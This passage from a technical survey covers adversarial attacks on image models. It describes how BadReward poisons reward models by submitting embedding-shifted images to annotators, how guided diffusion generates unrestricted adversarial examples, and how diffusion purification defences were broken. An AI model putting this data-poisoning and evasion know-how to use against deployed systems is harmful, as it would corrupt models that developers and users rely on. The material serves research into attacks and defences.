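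The protector is at a disadvantage. An attacker on a classifier can study the system before choosing an image, but the protector has to choose first, and anyone who has the picture can try new tools on it for years. The cleaning steps that defend a classifier, such as the redrawing that Akbarian and colleagues use, also strip the protection from a photograph, so better defences for encoders would tend to weaken this kind of protection.

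### Poisoned preferences

In all these cases, someone changes an input and the model's weights stay the same. Data poisoning instead changes what a model learns, and the inputs it later receives can be ordinary. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes BadReward, a data poisoning attack on reward models.

Many reward models keep a public encoder, such as CLIP's, frozen and train only a small network on top, using people's choices between pairs of images. BadReward exploits the frozen encoder. The attacker takes a good picture of a fruit bowl and changes each colour value by at most 8/255 to move the picture's embedding towards that of a picture of strawberries. The attacker then submits it to annotators beside a worse picture. The annotators honestly choose the good one, and the reward model learns to give high scores to embeddings that indicate strawberries when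 the prompt is about fruit.

Duan and colleagues used training data with about 44,900 clean pairs, and such pairs made up 2% of the total. They measured how often the reward model preferred an image with the attacker's chosen feature to one without it. For strawberries, the rate rose from 55.5% to 100% with a CLIP reward model and from 52.3% to 98.4% with ImageReward. Across six such goals, the poisoned models preferred the chosen feature in 88% to 100% of comparisons.

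The images in that comparison are not perturbed. The reward model scores real strawberries too highly, and a generator trained on it learns to draw them. The attacker's feature then appeared in up to 96.88% of the images for the relevant prompts. Poisoning also differs from reward hacking, in which the generator finds errors that nobody planted. The developer would have to retrain the reward model and then any generator trained on it, because discarding a suspicious picture would not help.

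Because the attack relies on reinforcement learning, it can only strengthen what a generator already does occasionally. A generator that never draws strawberries for "fruit" would never receive the extra reward. The attacker must also know which public encoder the reward model uses and be able to submit images for annotation. Duan and colleagues assume this access and do not demonstrate it on a real platform. Fine-tuning on human preferences, the training stage the attack targets, has become common. In their survey of 14 text-to-image models, all five released since August 2025 with a public technical report had used it.

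## Guided diffusion used to attack and defend classifiers

Most attacks on pretrained encoders start from an existing picture and change it slightly. An attacker with a diffusion model can instead generate a new picture of a tiger, using the classifier under attack to guide the sampling toward a wrong label. A defender can use the same diffusion model to redraw a suspicious picture before classifying it.

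### Guidance towards a wrong label

Let $y$ be the class that the picture should show and $a$ the wrong label that the attacker wants from the classifier $f$. A generator trained with labels supplies $p(x \mid y)$, and the classifier supplies $p_f(a \mid x)$. Guidance at scale $s$ then aims at the density

$$p(x \mid y)\; p_f(a \mid x)^s$$

The first factor is higher for realistic pictures of $y$, and the second is higher for pictures that the classifier gets wrong. There is no original photograph to perturb, so there is no perturbation budget.

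If sampling were exact, the attack would only have to find mistakes that the classifier already makes. Suppose the classifier gives label $a$ a probability of 0.9 on 1% of the generator's tigers and 0.001 on the rest. At $s = 1$, the share of such mistakes among the samples becomes

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 90\%$$

and each of them is a tiger that the generator could have drawn without guidance. Real samplers follow an approximate gradient, often from a classifier trained only on clean images, so they may add invisible patterns instead.

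Researchers call the results unrestricted adversarial examples, an idea Song and colleagues introduced in 2018 using GANs. *NatADiff* defines them as all images with $f(x) \neq O(x)$, where $O$ is an oracle, an imaginary person who always labels images correctly. The definition also covers ordinary adversarial examples and real photographs that a classifier gets wrong, which the paper calls natural adversarial examples.

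### AdvDiff

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, attacked ImageNet classifiers with a pretrained generator that they did not retrain.

1. The generator takes an ordinary sampling step towards class $y$ with classifier-free guidance, which gives $x_{t-1}$.
2. The program computes the classifier's gradient for the wrong label at $x_{t-1}$ and moves the image along it, to $x_{t-1} + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla \log p_f(a \mid x_{t-1})$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the sampling step.
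3. When the picture is finished, the program computes the same kind of gradient for it and adds a multiple of that gradient to the starting noise.
4. Sampling starts again from the changed noise, and the program keeps any picture that the classifier labels $a$.

Step 2 is classifier guidance with a different label. Dai and colleagues found that this guidance has little effect early in sampling, because the classifier cannot classify very noisy images. They also tried a version that lowers the probability of the true label without targeting a particular wrong one. They attacked a ResNet-50, then tested the same images on other classifiers.

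| Images | Fooled ResNet-50 | Fooled ResNet-152 | Fooled Inception v3 | Fooled ViT-B | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator without attack | – | – | – | – | 12.3 | 385.5 |
| AdvDiff, chosen wrong label | 99.8% | 20.5% | 14.9% | 17.8% | 16.2 | 343.8 |
| AdvDiff, any wrong label | 99.5% | 52.0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 22.8 | 220.8 |

Adversarial training offered little protection. The chosen-label version fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 92.4% of the time, compared with 56.2% for AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255.

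The quality columns are hard to interpret because, as Dai and colleagues point out, an attack that transfers to Inception lowers the Inception Score even if the images are no worse. The any-label version transfers better and scores worse, so some of its apparent loss of quality may come from fooling Inception.

### NatADiff

NatADiff builds on the observation that real photographs often mislead classifiers because they contain something typical of another class. In one example from the paper, a ResNet-50 labels a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplow. NatADiff therefore steers the generator towards pictures that mix the two classes, in addition to using the classifier's gradient.

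1. At each step, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise with no prompt, with the true class as the prompt, and with a prompt that names both classes.
2. The program combines the predictions. If $v_y$ and $v_{ay}$ are the differences that the single-class and two-class prompts make, the prediction becomes $\epsilon_\theta + \omega(1 - \mu)\,v_y + \rho\mu\, v_{ay}$, where $\omega$ and $\rho$ are guidance scales and $\mu$ sets the share of the mixture.
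3. The classifier scores several altered copies of the estimated clean picture, and the sampler follows the gradient of the combined score, rescaled to length one.
4. At some noise levels, the sampler adds noise back and repeats the step, which gives the generator a chance to repair unrealistic changes.
5. If the classifier doesn't give the wrong label at the end, the program tries again with stronger guidance.

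The paper compares NatADiff with AdvDiff's guidance, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a ResNet-50 target for both. The wrong label is either random or the one whose name is closest to the true class in CLIP's text space. The third column is the average error rate of eight other classifiers, and the last is the distance from ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that classifiers tend to mislabel.

| Images | ResNet-50 errors | Errors of eight others | FID, ordinary photographs | FID, ImageNet-A |
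|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 5.3% | 5.7% | 58.0 | 94.7 |
| Photographs altered by PGD | 99.4% | 7.3% | – | – |
| AdvDiff guidance, random label | 99.6% | 31.4% | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| NatADiff, random label | 96.9% | 51.8% | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| AdvDiff guidance, similar label | 99.9% | 38.9% | 50.2 | 92.7 |
| NatADiff, similar label | 99.3% | 64.3% | 51.4 | 95.9 |

NatADiff's images mislead other classifiers much more often. With random labels, they are also closer to ImageNet-A by FID, though further from ordinary photographs. These FID figures are rough because each run had only 2,000 images and even real photographs have an FID of 58.0.

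The 31.4% for AdvDiff's guidance probably overstates how well that attack transfers. The comparison lacks a row for Stable Diffusion pictures made without any attack, and the results suggest that classifiers mislabel many of those. Whichever classifier the guidance targeted, the others mislabelled between 26% and 40% of its random-label pictures. When the defender averaged the ResNet-50's answers over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies, its error rate fell from 99.6% to 35.2%, close to the rate for classifiers the attack hadn't targeted. AdvDiff's guidance therefore seems to add only a fragile pattern to a picture that the generator would have drawn anyway, even though no budget limits the change. NatADiff describes the effect in much the same way.

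The same treatment had much less effect on NatADiff's pictures, lowering the error rate only from 96.9% to 85.7%. However, NatADiff takes about 103 seconds per picture, compared with 0.3 seconds for projected gradient descent.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, list 18 papers that use diffusion models against image classifiers, face recognition and object detectors. Some guide sampling as AdvDiff does, while others convert an existing photograph into the generator's latent code and alter that code. Only one of the 18 has an entry for attackers with no access to the target's weights or to a similar model. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) covers that case by querying the target during sampling, so the attacker needs no substitute model. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*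 (2026) applies adversarial guidance to laser-scanner data.

### Whose label counts

A generated image has no original image to take a label from, so an attack succeeds only if people still recognize the image as class $y$. During sampling, the class-conditional generator serves as a proxy for human judgment, and it can be wrong.

NatADiff shows how this happens on the boundary between two classes. When $\mu$ was large, some pictures contained both objects, and in others the wrong class had replaced the true one. If a burger has turned into a banana, a classifier that labels it "banana" is correct, but the success rate counts it as fooled. Such pictures also inflate transfer, because every accurate classifier gives the same "wrong" label. Raising $\mu$ from 0 to 0.5 increased the average success rate over all nine classifiers from 52.1% to 69.5%, and part of that rise may come from pictures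 that had changed class. The researchers chose $\mu = 0.2$ after looking at the results.

They then asked 22 people about 60 pictures each. People reported the true class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%. So at most about 9 percentage points of the measured transfer could come from pictures that no longer showed the true class. The study covered 148 easily recognised classes, so it provides little evidence about similar dog breeds, which are often the targets of similar-label attacks and which untrained people confuse. Participants also could not answer "both", which is the difficult case.

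Dai and colleagues had people check labels only for handwritten digits. Twenty people each judged 50 images per method. They said the digit had changed in 102 of 1,000 judgments for AdvDiff and 425 of 1,000 for an earlier GAN attack. For ImageNet, the researchers relied on precision and recall, which do not measure whether people would agree with the label.

People disagree about some pictures even when they label them carefully. If 55% of people call an animal a wolf and 45% call it a husky, a majority vote makes "husky" an error, even though two people picked at random would disagree 49.5% of the time. A classifier's answer is good evidence of a fault only when it differs from people's answers more than those answers differ from each other. Reznik and colleagues made this comparison for robust classifiers.

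### Counterfactual explanations

A visual counterfactual explanation answers the question "what would this picture have to look like for the classifier to say $a$?" It should be realistic, stay close to the original and change the classifier's answer. Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, describe an attack called ScoreAG that has almost the same three requirements. To alter a photograph $x^*$ of class $y$, it follows

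$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid y) + s_x \nabla \log p(x^* \mid x_t) + s_y \nabla \log p(f = a \mid x_t)$$

The second term pulls the estimated clean picture $\hat x_0$ towards $x^*$ by penalising the squared distance between them, and the third is the classifier's gradient at $\hat x_0$. ScoreAG differs from a counterfactual mainly in the first term, which holds the generator to the original class because people must still see $y$, whereas a counterfactual may let the object become an $a$.

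| What happens to the picture | As an attack | As an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The change is invisible | Success | Failure, since the viewer learns nothing |
| The object turns into the new class | Failure | Success |
| The object stays, but something else visibly changes | Success | Success, and it exposes a wrong cue |

One of ScoreAG's examples fits the last row. The method removed a small fish from a photograph of a tiger shark, and the classifier changed its label to "hammer shark". The largest change to any colour value was 188 out of 255 brightness steps, far outside any usual perturbation budget, but the image still showed a tiger shark. The attack succeeded, which hints that the classifier uses the fish as a cue.

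*DiG-IN* (2024), by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, uses guided generation to investigate classifiers. It optimises pictures for objectives computed from a classifier's outputs, producing counterfactuals and pictures on which two classifiers disagree as strongly as possible. If such a picture has one correct label, at least one of the classifiers must be wrong about it, so the search also finds unrestricted adversarial examples without deciding beforehand which classifier to fool. Explanations need visible changes, so *DocVCE*, the method for explaining document classifiers, filters the classifier's gradient to suppress the invisible changes that an attacker would want.

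What separates the two is therefore the intended effect on the viewer. The pictures alone may not reveal it.

### Cleaning an image before classifying it

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a diffusion model to defend an ordinary classifier. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the incoming image, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and passes the result to the classifier. Neither model needs retraining, and the defender doesn't have to know which attack to expect.

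The noise drowns the perturbation at single pixels but not as a whole, although the defence is usually explained as if it did both. On CIFAR-10, with brightness on a scale from −1 to 1, 100 of the 1,000 noising steps give $\alpha_t \approx 0.90$ and $\sigma_t \approx 0.32$. A perturbation of 8/255 is then about 0.06 per colour value, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. But if all 3,072 values move by that much, the perturbation has a length of $0.06 \times \sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 3.3$, which is ten standard deviations of the noise along the perturbation's direction. The generator therefore has to remove the surviving pattern while keeping the picture.

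More noise makes DiffPure a stronger defense but destroys image detail. *ADBM* (2024) tested DiffPure with 100 to 150 noising steps. As the steps increased, accuracy under attack rose from 42.16% to 49.02%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 92.38% to 87.89%.

ScoreAG purifies an image by guided sampling from pure noise. The guidance keeps only the term that pulls the sample towards the received image. It omits the attack term, and it omits the class because the defender doesn't know it. Kollovieh and colleagues tested this against attackers who did not have access to the purifier, which is a weak test because an attacker may know about the defence.

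### How measured robustness fell

To test a purifier against an informed attacker, researchers need the gradient of the classifier's loss through the whole cleaning process. Computing it in full takes too much memory, as it does when fine-tuning a generator, so DiffPure's first evaluation approximated it. An attack that uses an inaccurate gradient often fails, which makes the purifier look more robust than it is.

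*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced the approximation with a more faithful one. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under attack fell from 74.38% to 46.84% for DiffPure and from 75.59% to 24.06% for GDMP, another diffusion purifier. SODEF, a defence without a diffusion model, scored 49.28% with exact gradients, below the 53.69% its classifier reached with no defence. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported drops of more than 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and more than 10 on ImageNet. A year later, *ADBM* still judged these corrections insufficient.

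Measured robustness also depended on the attack. In Lee and Kim's experiments, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, the standard test for adversarially trained classifiers, and 46.84% under projected gradient descent averaged over the defence's randomness. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overstate the robustness of diffusion defences, but uses it with full gradients so that its results remain comparable with those for adversarial training.

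The purifier adds different noise each time, which creates a second problem. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that testing each image once underestimates the risk from an attacker who resubmits it. Suppose each cleaning of an image leads to a wrong answer with probability 0.2. A single test puts robustness at 80%, but the chance that ten submissions all get the right answer is $0.8^{10}$, about 11%. Taking a majority vote over 11 cleaned copies would cut the chance of a wrong answer to about 1%. The vote stops helping once more than half of the cleanings fail.

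Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected several faults in earlier gradient code and accounted for repeated submissions, and robustness fell below 17.19%. Majority voting recovered part of it, but smooth perturbations that change many neighbouring pixels together reduced robustness to about zero even with voting. That result is not directly comparable with the others, because those perturbations are limited by a measure of visual similarity instead of the usual budget per pixel.

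Kassis and colleagues attribute the collapse to the fact that the generator is itself a neural network, which an attacker can mislead. On their account, the attack makes the purifier produce pictures that the classifier gets wrong, so the purifier does not reliably return images to the natural distribution. Two other papers give further reason to doubt that it does. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes much of the defence's strength to its randomness, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that purifiers usually smooth or redirect a perturbation without restoring the original image.

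*TARO* (2026) tests a newer purifier against the same smooth perturbations. It confirms 0.0% robust accuracy for two standard diffusion purifiers and reports that its own method stays substantially more robust. That result comes from 64 images, tested three times.

Pictures made by guided sampling are a different challenge for purification, because purifiers are built to remove small perturbations and the generator has already made these pictures look realistic. In NatADiff's tests, DiffPure cut the ResNet-50's error rate on AdvDiff's random-label pictures from 99.6% to 35.0%, about as much as the crops and rotations had. On NatADiff's similar-label pictures, it cut the rate only from 99.3% to 71.3%. DiffPure also introduced errors. Photographs altered to fool the ResNet-50 had barely affected Inception v3, but purifying them raised Inception v3's error rate from 11.8% to 30.8%.
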